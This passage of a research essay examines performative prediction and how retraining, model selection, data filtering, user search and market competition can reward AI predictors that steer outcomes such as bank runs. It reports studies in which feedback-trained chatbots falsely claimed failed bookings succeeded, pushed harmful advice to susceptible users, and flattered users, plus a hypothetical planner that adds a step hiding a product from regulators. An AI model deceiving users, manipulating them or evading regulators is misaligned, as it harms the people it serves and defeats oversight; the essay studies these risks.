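In the group always predicted to take only Box B, the share who did so stayed about the same. In the group always predicted to take both boxes, the share who took only Box B fell to 30.6% in the last round, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time. Accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came entirely from changes in people's choices, but a customer who saw only the accuracy figures might think the system had improved.

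People may have learned from their payoffs, which is a simpler explanation than faith in AI. If the system always predicts "both boxes", Box B is always empty, so anyone who takes only Box B gets nothing and has an obvious reason to take both next time. Study 4 had no group in which Box B was always empty for a reason unrelated to predictions, so it can't distinguish this learning from a change in how people think about predictions. In either case, an arbitrary prediction determined the payoffs, people adapted to them, and the prediction came true more often.

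Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% who took only Box B with a random device. The two figures come from different studies, and the gap might have closed after more than five rounds. The stakes were also only a few dollars.

### A famous investor's forecasts

In capital markets, a forecaster with a great reputation can move far larger sums, but not always in the direction of the forecast. When an investor as famous as Warren Buffett buys a stock, others may buy it too, which raises the price and at first makes the investor look right. If the company's profits later disappoint, the price falls again.

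A negative forecast can be self-fulfilling and self-defeating at the same time. Suppose a group of investment funds has $4 billion to invest in four projects that cost $1 billion each. The projects will return 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, or 12.5% on average. A famous investor announces that the funds will return less than 15%, which would be correct if nobody reacted. Investors then withdraw half the money, and shares in the funds fall, as expected after bad news. But if the managers can tell good projects from bad ones, they keep the best two, and the average return rises to 17.5%, which makes the forecast wrong.

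The announcement moved $2 billion and made the forecast wrong, although the forecast would have been right without the announcement. People who looked only at the returns might then trust the investor less. To judge such a forecaster's skill fairly, they would need forecasts that nobody had acted on.

A forecaster can therefore greatly influence events without controlling them. The investor changed what a whole industry did but couldn't make the forecast come true. Someone who wanted a specific result would have had to work out how both the other investors and the fund managers would react.

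### Hitting a difficult target by accident

This suggests a defence of predictors that have a lot of influence but no control incentive. Disasters such as an AI system escaping human oversight require many things to go wrong in a particular way, and influence without an aim is very unlikely to bring that about. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) compares some parts of the world to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if people fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

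Suppose a disaster happens only if 20 events all go the wrong way, and a predictor's answers settle each event at random between two outcomes. The chance of disaster is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Giving the predictor more influence over each event doesn't raise that chance, because all 20 would still have to go the wrong way at random. Bengio and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that very few predictors with a given training loss would be dangerous.

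The defence is strong against disasters of this kind, but much weaker when many different answers would do harm. In the bank example, any forecast of 40% or more starts a run, so the predictor doesn't have to give one particular number. A run requires thousands of people to act together, but the predictor doesn't have to organise them, because each depositor who withdraws money gives the others a reason to do the same.

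Sometimes a predictor does harm whichever answer it gives. Suppose 5,000 drivers want to cross a city in the same hour, and there are ten roads, each with room for 1,000 cars. Each road would get 500 cars if the drivers spread out evenly. But if a navigation service tells all of them that the same road is clear and they believe it, that road gets 5,000. Whichever road the service names will jam, because everyone gets the same answer at the same time.

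### One error, a million users

When many people get the same answer from a predictor, its mistakes also have different effects. Suppose a million patients ask whether they can safely take two common drugs together, and the correct answer is no. If each patient asks a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 patients get bad advice, and practically never more than 11,000.

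Now suppose they all ask the same predictor, which also has a 1% chance of being wrong on this question. There is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average is still 10,000 patients, but hospitals that could treat 10,000 poisonings might be overwhelmed by a million. Cutting the predictor's error rate to 0.1% would lower the average to 1,000 without changing the worst case.

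The "difficult target" defence can easily fail here. In the mental-health chatbot example, the wrong answers all come from a single mistake, so the chance of a million of them together is 1%. Similarly, if a government has tied its response to the forecast, a single false warning of a missile attack could be catastrophic without any coordination by the predictor.

A shared predictor does have an advantage, because once someone finds the mistake, the operator can correct it for everyone at once. With a million separate advisers, many would go on giving the wrong answer. How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm happens. A slow increase in side effects leaves time to notice and fix the error, while a bank run or a missile launch may not.

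Influence without an aim often isn't random, so the defence is also wrong to treat it as if it were. Suppose a recommendation system makes 10,000 changes to a person's opinions, each by one step. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the opinions typically end up about 100 steps from where they started. If the changes all go the same way, the opinions end up 10,000 steps away. Influence can be consistent like this without anyone having chosen its direction. The radiotherapy model, for example, always moved treatment away from the same group of patients. Such consistency can arise even before users or markets start to favour forecasts with particular effects.

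### Where removing the incentive is enough

Farquhar and colleagues state the condition that a world has to meet for the defence to work. They want to train agents that have no incentive to control what they call delicate parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, where it is hard to specify a good outcome and easy for deliberate influence to do harm.

A path-specific objective does not reward an agent for any benefit it gets by changing something delicate. In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, training scores every action as though the person were still standing there, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long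 way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will still take the short way.

An agent with no incentive to influence people may still harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require that side effects on the delicate part of the world be unlikely to be bad. They call a part that meets this condition "stable", a term unrelated to performative stability. A puzzle box is stable in this sense because only deliberate pressure opens it, but the bank is not, because an ordinary forecast of 40% is enough to ruin it. They point out that several earlier proposals for removing incentives implicitly depend on the same condition.

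Researchers tested a method for removing a recommendation system's incentive to change users' interests. They simulated a service that recommends articles, with ten types of user and ten topics, and assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed the change in interests with almost no loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even completely random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Interests shifted faster when users saw the same topic repeatedly, which is what an accurate system tends to show them. Because the effect of articles on interests was assumed, the results can't be used to estimate how much real users change. They do show how a system can influence people more as it gets better at its job, even without an incentive to influence them.

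Instability is easier to show than stability. A single bank run after an ordinary forecast proves that the bank is vulnerable, while years of calm under a 5% forecast prove little. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it may be a reasonable assumption for systems that can be isolated, such as the software that calculates an agent's reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures.

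They suggest that political beliefs may belong in the latter group, because most people can think for themselves when they are influenced from many directions. That is plausible for a predictor that is one source among hundreds, but less so for one that most people consult and trust more than any other source, because the other sources would have less influence and many of them might be repeating its answers.

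## How retraining and model choice can reward influence

The development process can favour predictors that influence outcomes, even if no training run gives them an incentive to control those outcomes. Developers save several copies of a model and pick one, tune the settings that control training, and retrain on new data. Any of these steps can create selection pressure by keeping or spreading some systems rather than others because of their effects.

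### Choosing a model by its live results

Suppose the newspaper's developer has two saved copies, or checkpoints, of a predictor. One forecasts a 5% chance of a run for every bank, and the other forecasts 99%. The newspaper's records come from calm years, when it printed forecasts of 5% and 5% of banks had a run. The table gives each copy's expected squared error in three tests.

| Test | Copy that forecasts 5% | Copy that forecasts 99% |
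|---|---|---|
| Records from the calm years | 0.0475 | 0.9311 |
| Live trial in which the paper keeps printing 5% and both copies forecast in secret | 0.0475 | 0.9311 |
| Live trial in which the paper prints each copy's forecasts in a different region | 0.0475 | 0.0099 |

Only the last test favours the 99% copy, because it scores each copy on outcomes that the copy's own forecasts helped cause. It measures performative risk, including the steering part. The developer may only want the more accurate model, but choosing it causes bank runs. The secret trial also uses live results, so using them isn't the problem in itself.

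Ordinary retraining fits a model to whatever happened, so it tends to settle on a stable forecast without comparing the world that forecast produces with the worlds other forecasts would produce. Choosing among candidate models by their error in live use makes that comparison, and it favours the model that makes the world easiest to predict.

Tuning can have the same effect, even when a setting seems unrelated to influence. Suppose the newspaper can base each month's forecast on five banks or five hundred, and the forecast starts at 5%. As described earlier, chance eventually moves the five-bank forecast to about 99%, while the five-hundred-bank forecast stays close to 5%. The long-run live error is about 0.012 with five banks and 0.048 with five hundred. A developer who compared these errors would naturally conclude that small samples produce better forecasts, and would adopt a setting that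 causes panics.

### The first experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this kind of selection in simulations. They call an incentive "hidden" if influencing the data would improve a learner's performance but the learner behaves as though it wouldn't. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive even if the performance measure stayed the same.

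The change they tested was population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. It trains many learners at once. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes random changes to learning settings such as the step size. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the method as two processes running at different speeds, in which each learner improves by small steps while selection and mutation change the population. A rule that applies only to the small steps therefore does not change how learners are selected.

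Krueger and colleagues began with two simple tasks they call unit tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance from the error at the next step, so it lowers the total expected error if that variance is large enough.

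In the other task, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but reduces its reward in the next round by 1. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect. It fails the test if it cooperates, because it is then giving up reward now to change the situation it will face later.

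The learners almost always passed both tests without population-based training, but often failed with it. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the learners failed only when the population was large enough and the intervals between rounds of copying were short. A larger population is more likely to include an unusual learner that does well by influencing its own data, and copying then spreads its behaviour.

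Agents cooperated even when the copying took place after every step, so that selection depended on only one step's reward. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward. Over several rounds, constant cooperators earn 0 and constant defectors earn −0.5, so selection based on current reward alone can favour cooperators.

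They tested this explanation without a population, using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, although it was set up to value only immediate reward. This happened only with a starting point the researchers had chosen, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the system puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Seeing a type of article makes that type of user more interested in it, and users who like the top article come back more often. The system learns only to predict clicks, but prediction gets easier if users' interests narrow or the less predictable users leave.

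Each of the 20 trials had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the simulated users. With population-based training, the most accurate learners replaced the least accurate every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster than without these replacements, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

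Faster learning doesn't explain all of this. Among learners with the same accuracy, those under selection had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Apparently only fairly good predictors could benefit from the influence that selection rewarded.

The simulation shows that selection can increase influence, but it doesn't measure how much this happens in a real service, because the researchers programmed in the effect of articles on users. The results also depended on the user types being about equally common at first, and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

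Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced failures almost to the level seen without selection, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and copying after every step. It also made every Q-learning run pass. In the recommender simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users. The researchers think it doesn't suit this case because the groups of users become less alike, and the best behaviour for one group may be wrong for another.

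The later work closest to these experiments extends the idea instead of repeating them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that choosing which recommender to deploy also means choosing how its users will change. In simulations, they trained a model to estimate those changes before a recommender is deployed. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies copying and mutation to language models and ranks checkpoints by their fitness. One of its tests uses Enigmata, a collection of puzzles whose answers don't depend on what the model says, so influence can't help there. It could help if developers used the same method to rank checkpoints by results that the models can change.

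### The arithmetic of selection

How much influence a developer selects by accident depends on the number of candidates and on how closely the criterion is related to influence. Suppose the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. The best of n candidates then scores, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends on n. If influence is linearly related to score, with correlation ρ, the winner's influence is on average ρ × m standard deviations above the mean.

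| Number of candidates | Winner's score (standard deviations above the mean) | Winner's influence if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.3 means that influence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores, so a developer could easily overlook it. Choosing from 1,000 candidates instead of 10 roughly doubles the gain. The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ, and is almost zero if they are nearly the same. If the standard deviation of their effects on the chance of a bank run is 2 percentage points, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an effect 1.5 points above average.

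Much larger gains require repeated rounds, and they add up only if the next candidates inherit some of the winner's influence, for example because the developer starts them from the winner's weights. The new candidates also have to differ from one another, and influence has to keep improving the score.

Let h be the share of the winner's influence that the next round's candidates inherit on average, and w the winner's influence. With 100 candidates per round, a correlation of 0.3 and the same spread every time,

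w(next round) = h × w(this round) + 0.75

| Share inherited | Winner's influence after 1 round | After 10 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 7.5 | None |

Population-based training copies the weights of the best-performing models, so new models inherit nearly everything from them. A developer who starts every new model from a random network passes on much less, but the models may still share data, code and settings. The gains from influence would shrink once outcomes were about as predictable as influence could make them.

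### Data shaped by earlier versions

A predictor trained on data that an earlier version has affected can go wrong even without any selection for influence. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that general practitioners could already see and act on version 3's scores when researchers were developing version 4. If a doctor helps a high-risk patient stay out of hospital, that patient may look low-risk in the new data. The next version could then give the patient a low score, and the patient could lose the help.

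A predictor can also determine which outcomes people see. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can bias the process and undermine the guarantee that it reaches a stable model. In a lending experiment, a method that accounted for the missing outcomes did almost as well as retraining with complete data.

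In both cases the new model learns the wrong lesson, but the process doesn't favour models because of their influence. Filtering the data by results changes that. Fine-tuning makes every example in a dataset more likely, while REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. So if a dataset contains only outputs that passed a check, fine-tuning on it pushes the model in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence and extends it to datasets that include outputs from earlier versions.

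Corrêa and colleagues also tested this filtering on a small language model, Qwen3 4B, with three kinds of planning problem and 1,000 tasks of each kind. A program discarded the plans that didn't work, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rest, then repeated the process. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% for both block-stacking and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and by 401% for planning the work of Mars rovers. Filtering can therefore optimize a model strongly without an explicit reward. The researchers warn that when users do the filtering, the implied reward is hard to control and could conflict with safety training.

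*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) calculates how such a preference builds up. In the paper's setup, people choose one of several outputs, and the next version of the model trains on the chosen ones. If people choose from a very large number, each round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r, where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model at first gives two kinds of answer equally often, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. That kind makes up 73% of answers after 10 rounds and over 99% after 50. The amount the average reward rises in each round depends on how much the rewards still vary, so it stops rising once nearly all outputs have the same reward.

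Retraining a model only on accurate forecasts can reward influence in the same way. Suppose a company trains a model to imitate its own past forecasts, but keeps only those that came true. At first, half the forecasts predict calm, with a 5% chance of panic, and half predict panic, with a 99% chance, each for a different bank. Because the forecasts affect what depositors do, 95% of the calm forecasts and 99% of the panic forecasts come true. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the odds of a panic forecast by 99/95, or about 1.04. The odds double after 17 rounds, and after 100 rounds about 98% of forecasts predict panic. If the company kept every forecast, the mix would stay at half and half.

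Adding data from outside the loop helps, but it doesn't remove the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers users whose tastes drift toward what a model shows them. If the model trains only on outputs that users picked, any output with a large enough initial advantage in both the model and the users' tastes eventually replaces all the others. With enough outside data in every round, the process reaches the same end point wherever it starts. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, even with outside data, the average reward ends up higher than in that data whenever rewards differ.

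### Predictors that learn from one another's effects

Predictors used on the same population also change each other's data. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the researcher Akhil Vaid describes a "model-eat-model world", in which a carelessly deployed model can disrupt current and future models and eventually make itself useless. For example, if one model prompts doctors to treat infections early, a second model may start to overestimate the risk of kidney failure.

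Developers score a counterfactual oracle only on answers that are randomly erased before anyone reads them, but this scoring can still reward influence when there are several predictors. Suppose two newspapers cover the same bank using copies of one predictor, and each has its own random device for erasing forecasts. When one paper's forecast is erased, the other usually still prints its own. If both copies forecast a 99% chance of a bank run, the printed forecast starts a run, and the erased forecast has an expected error of 0.0099. If both forecast 5%, the expected error is 0.0475. A developer who keeps the version with the lower error on erased answers will choose the one that forecasts 99%.

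The problem disappears if both papers use the same device, because their forecasts are then erased together. The problem also depends on comparing versions by their scores. A method that only fits the erased forecasts to what happened would follow the depositors' behaviour, and could settle on either 5% or 99%.

Context swapping has a similar limit. It stops a learner from gaining an advantage over others in its group, but one learner's influence can still make prediction easier for the whole group. A developer who runs several groups and keeps the most accurate one would again be selecting for influence. Benign curation of training data may also backfire when several models interact, according to earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that Wei and colleagues cite.

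### A series of compliant training runs

Consequence-invariant training rules out the most direct of these routes. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment, and allow only measures calculated from the fixed dataset. In the first table, developers could therefore use only the test on past records, which favours the 5% copy.

The observed effects of a deployed predictor may enter a later run's larger dataset as ordinary records. This doesn't by itself reward influence. Suppose version 1 publishes a forecast of 5% for several years and then, during a crisis, 99%. Version 2 makes a separate estimate for each published forecast, and its training doesn't favour the forecast that made depositors more predictable. Each run also has a single target, the posterior for its dataset, so there is no set of equally good models to choose from on the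 basis of live results.

A series of such runs can therefore stay free of selection for influence if every run starts from a random network, the developers record effects whether or not the forecasts came true, and nobody uses live results to decide which predictors, settings or designs to keep.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and its scope is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues say in their introduction that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors, which seems to cover decisions made between training runs. But their formal requirement covers only what happens within one run. A company could meet that requirement in every run and still base the next version on whichever design had the lowest error in deployment.

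Selection of this kind would usually be slow. The best of three designs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.3, each release gains about 0.25 standard deviations of influence. Over ten releases, the gain adds up to about 2.5 standard deviations if each design passes on all its influence, but never exceeds about 0.36 if each passes on 30%. Selection would be faster with automated searches over hundreds of designs, or if each training run started from the previous version's weights to save computing power. Reusing weights would also weaken the safety theorem, because its estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are refers to the networks that training starts from.

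Accurate predictors trained on the same data should give similar answers, so choosing between them should make little difference. The software that decides which self-consistent forecast to release can make a much larger difference, since its options in the bank example are 94 points apart. Bengio and colleagues list acceptable criteria for this choice, including performance on fixed data and predicted harm, but not live accuracy. If an operator tuned the software on live accuracy anyway, it would learn to release the 99% forecast, even if the predictor had no incentive to control outcomes.

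Selection can also happen without anyone calculating an error rate. Suppose a company withdraws a predictor the first time events contradict it. If outcomes at different banks are independent, a predictor that always publishes a 5% chance of a run has about a 36% chance of still being in use after 20 forecasts, while one that always publishes 99% has about an 82% chance. A company that started with equal numbers of both would soon be using mostly predictors that cause bank runs.

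## How users and markets can reward influence

Even if a developer follows every rule of consequence-invariant training and never chooses a model by its live results, people outside the developer's control can still create selection pressure. Users can search through a predictor's answers for the one that suits their purposes, and customers decide which predictors stay on the market.

### Turning forecasts into a plan

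Consider again the speculator who has bet against a bank and can ask a predictor about rumours. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rumours, and that spreading one at random would lead to a run about 5% of the time. The speculator writes a short program that does the following:

1. List the 1,000 rumours.
2. Ask the predictor, for each one, how likely a run is if that rumour spreads.
3. Pick the rumour with the highest forecast, say 80%.
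4. Spread it, record what happens, and start again.

Every answer in step 2 is honest, and nothing in the predictor favours one rumour over another. But with a few lines of code, a user has given the program as a whole the control incentive that the developer removed from the predictor. The program chooses a rumour to maximize the speculator's profit, and its choice affects the chance of a run, which would increase that profit.

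AI researchers build planners in much the same way. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) defines planning as using a simulator or a model of the world to help choose actions. One of its examples is MuZero, a game-playing system that simulates possible futures with a learned model and picks the move with the best predicted results. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) simulates each candidate action, discards any that it predicts will break a safety rule, and picks the remaining action with the highest predicted value. A predictor that can predict what would happen if the user took a given action can serve as the world model in such a planner.

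The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of "tool AI", as saying that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity. The difference is that the tool then displays the result, whereas the agent carries it out. Karnofsky considered the tool much safer because a person can look at the result and decide against it. That protects against plans the user would reject, but it may not stop a plan that makes the bank fail, because the speculator wants that outcome.

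Search also weakens the "difficult target" defence. In the earlier example, a disaster required 20 events to go the wrong way, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. If a user can take either of two actions at each event, they can identify the harmful one every time by asking the predictor about both, which takes only 40 questions in total. Bengio and colleagues argue that reliably reaching such an unlikely outcome requires a signal of how close one is to it. Their training method withholds that signal from the predictor, but users can get it from the predictor's forecasts.

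A harmless goal can lead to harmful plans too. Suppose a company asks for the plan most likely to get a new product to market. The best ordinary plan works 70% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that a regulator will stop it, so its forecast chance of success is 56%. Adding a step that hides the product from the regulator raises the forecast to 70%. A program that picks the plan with the highest forecast will include the deception, although nobody asked for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that asking an AI for action plans could bring back this kind of risk even without a reward function. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may well use the AI itself, since it is one of the most effective resources its user has.

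Bengio and colleagues require goals to appear in auditable code. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an audit of the operator's software wouldn't cover a program that a customer writes at home.

### Why the highest forecast is usually too high

The plan with the highest forecast also tends to be one that the predictor has overestimated. Suppose every plan has a 50% chance of success, but each forecast is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. When someone compares several plans and picks the one with the highest forecast, they will usually pick a plan forecast at 60%, which is 10 percentage points too high.

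| Plans compared | Chance that at least one forecast is 60% | Average highest forecast | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60.0% | 50% |

The forecast for any plan chosen in advance is right on average, but the highest forecast is not. This is known as the optimizer's curse, a name that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. If F₁ to Fₙ are the forecasts for n plans, then

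E[max(F₁, …, Fₙ)] ≥ max(E[F₁], …, E[Fₙ])

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses to derive the same bias.

The bias can also lead users to the wrong plan, because choosing the highest forecast favours the plans that the predictor forecasts least accurately. Suppose one familiar plan has a 55% chance of success and the predictor correctly forecasts 55%, while nine unfamiliar plans each have a 50% chance and get forecasts of 40% or 60%, as before. At least one of the nine will get 60% in 511 cases out of 512, so the user will almost always pass over the best plan.

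An exact Bayesian predictor with a sound prior would avoid this, because its forecasts already allow for how unreliable the evidence is. In the table, it would predict 50% every time, because the difference between 40% and 60% is noise. But real networks only approximate the posterior, and a search through many plans tends to find the ones where the approximation is too optimistic.

Good results on the usual accuracy tests don't rule this out. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied software that matches refugees with the cities where it predicts they are most likely to find work. They built a simulation in which no way of assigning people could do better than chance. When they evaluated the software's assignments using a model's own predictions, as published studies had done, employment appeared to rise by around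 60%. Those studies had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

Bastani and colleagues showed that this method can produce arbitrarily large false gains even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and researchers use separate data to choose the assignments and to evaluate them. Researchers often defend the method by citing one or more of these conditions.

A second model can fail to catch the error. Suppose two drugs each work for 50% of patients, and 90% of past patients took drug A. The model correctly forecasts 50% for drug A, but for drug B it forecasts 60% for one half of patients and 40% for the other half. These mistakes affect only a tenth of the records, so they raise the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.251. But if doctors give each patient the drug with the higher forecast, half of them get B, and the model predicts an average success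 rate of 55% when the real rate is still 50%. A second model that makes the same mistakes about drug B will agree with the first, even if researchers trained it on different patients.

Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and 53 of them relied on a model's predictions to measure those gains. Some of the gains may still be real. Bastani and colleagues say that one of the refugee-matching teams has since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't depend on predicted outcomes.

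Searching for safe plans has the same problem in reverse, because the plan with the lowest predicted harm is likely to be one whose harm the predictor underestimates.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related danger for models that predict text. Getting more out of such a model means asking about less likely situations, which adds risk. Suppose a dangerous AI wrote one in 1,000 documents and people wrote the rest. Half of the AI's documents contain a brilliant plan, compared with one in 10,000 of those by people. If a user asks the model for the rest of a document that contains a brilliant plan, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 83%. An accurate model would therefore mostly predict what that AI would write.

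### What happens when approval is the reward

Users also reward answers they like, and this affects which systems survive. The best evidence comes from chat assistants and other text generators that developers optimize for approval. It shows what selection for approval can do, but not that a pure predictor has undergone it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, booking a trip, advice about a risky decision, and political questions. After a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users to act on harmful desires, including drug use and violence. The booking assistant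 learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave honest reports worse ratings.

In another version of the therapy test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave the harmful advice only to them. A test on typical users could easily miss this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change.

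Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the training data, but this didn't help much, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. The study involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems.

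Competition can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the message most people chose. A second method, usually a little more effective, also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons. The table shows how often another AI model found harmful content before and after training with the second method.

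| Type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Almost every measure got worse, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which beat the original model's posts in about 57.5% of comparisons. Llama's posts also became more popular but contained less disinformation than before, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

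Selection may not explain all of the increase either. With the simpler training method, Qwen's false product claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although its sales pitches won only 0.08 percentage points more often. A test with real people confirmed that training made Llama's sales pitches more persuasive, with participants choosing the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The test covered only one model and one task.

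### From training to choosing a product

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

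The decision to release the update also depended on users' approval. OpenAI gave the finished model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive user reactions. Choosing a model this way doesn't require any training on ratings. A company could use user reactions to choose between two finished predictors whose weights never change.

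Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people prefer a flattering AI. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either took their side or disagreed with them. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves as about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

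Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments that compared AI systems directly, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the flattering AI and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not whether people came back or paid, and had no neutral AI for comparison. But a predictor could please people in similar ways. A founder may prefer a service that gives their startup a 90% chance of success to one that gives it 10%.

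### Can users influence a predictor with fixed weights?

One reply is that users can't change a predictor whose weights stay fixed. LawZero points out that developers train assistants to please people, whereas its own design doesn't reward the predictor for pleasing anyone. If nobody retrains the predictor on users' reactions, its forecasts won't become more optimistic, no matter how many founders like them.

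This is a good answer to the studies by Williams and colleagues and by El and Zou, because training on approval produced the harmful behaviour in those studies. It doesn't address search, since the speculator's program works just as well with fixed weights, and it doesn't prevent customers from choosing between products.

Suppose two companies, one honest and one too optimistic, sell fixed predictors to founders. Each month, 80% of the honest company's customers stay and 90% of the optimistic company's do, and everyone who leaves switches to the other company. If the companies start with equal shares, the optimistic one has about 65% of customers after six months and eventually two-thirds. Neither predictor has changed, but the average founder now gets a more optimistic forecast. If the honest company then copies its competitor to survive, the next generation of predictors will be more optimistic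 too.

The fixed-weights reply is therefore strongest when there is only one predictor, or when competing predictors give nearly the same answers, as accurate approximations of the same posterior would. Even then, customers could choose between the products built around the predictors. A company whose guardrail withholds 10% of answers might lose customers to one that withholds 1%, even if both use the same predictor. Bengio and colleagues' ban on selecting predictors by their effects applies only to developers who adopt their design, not to customers or competitors.

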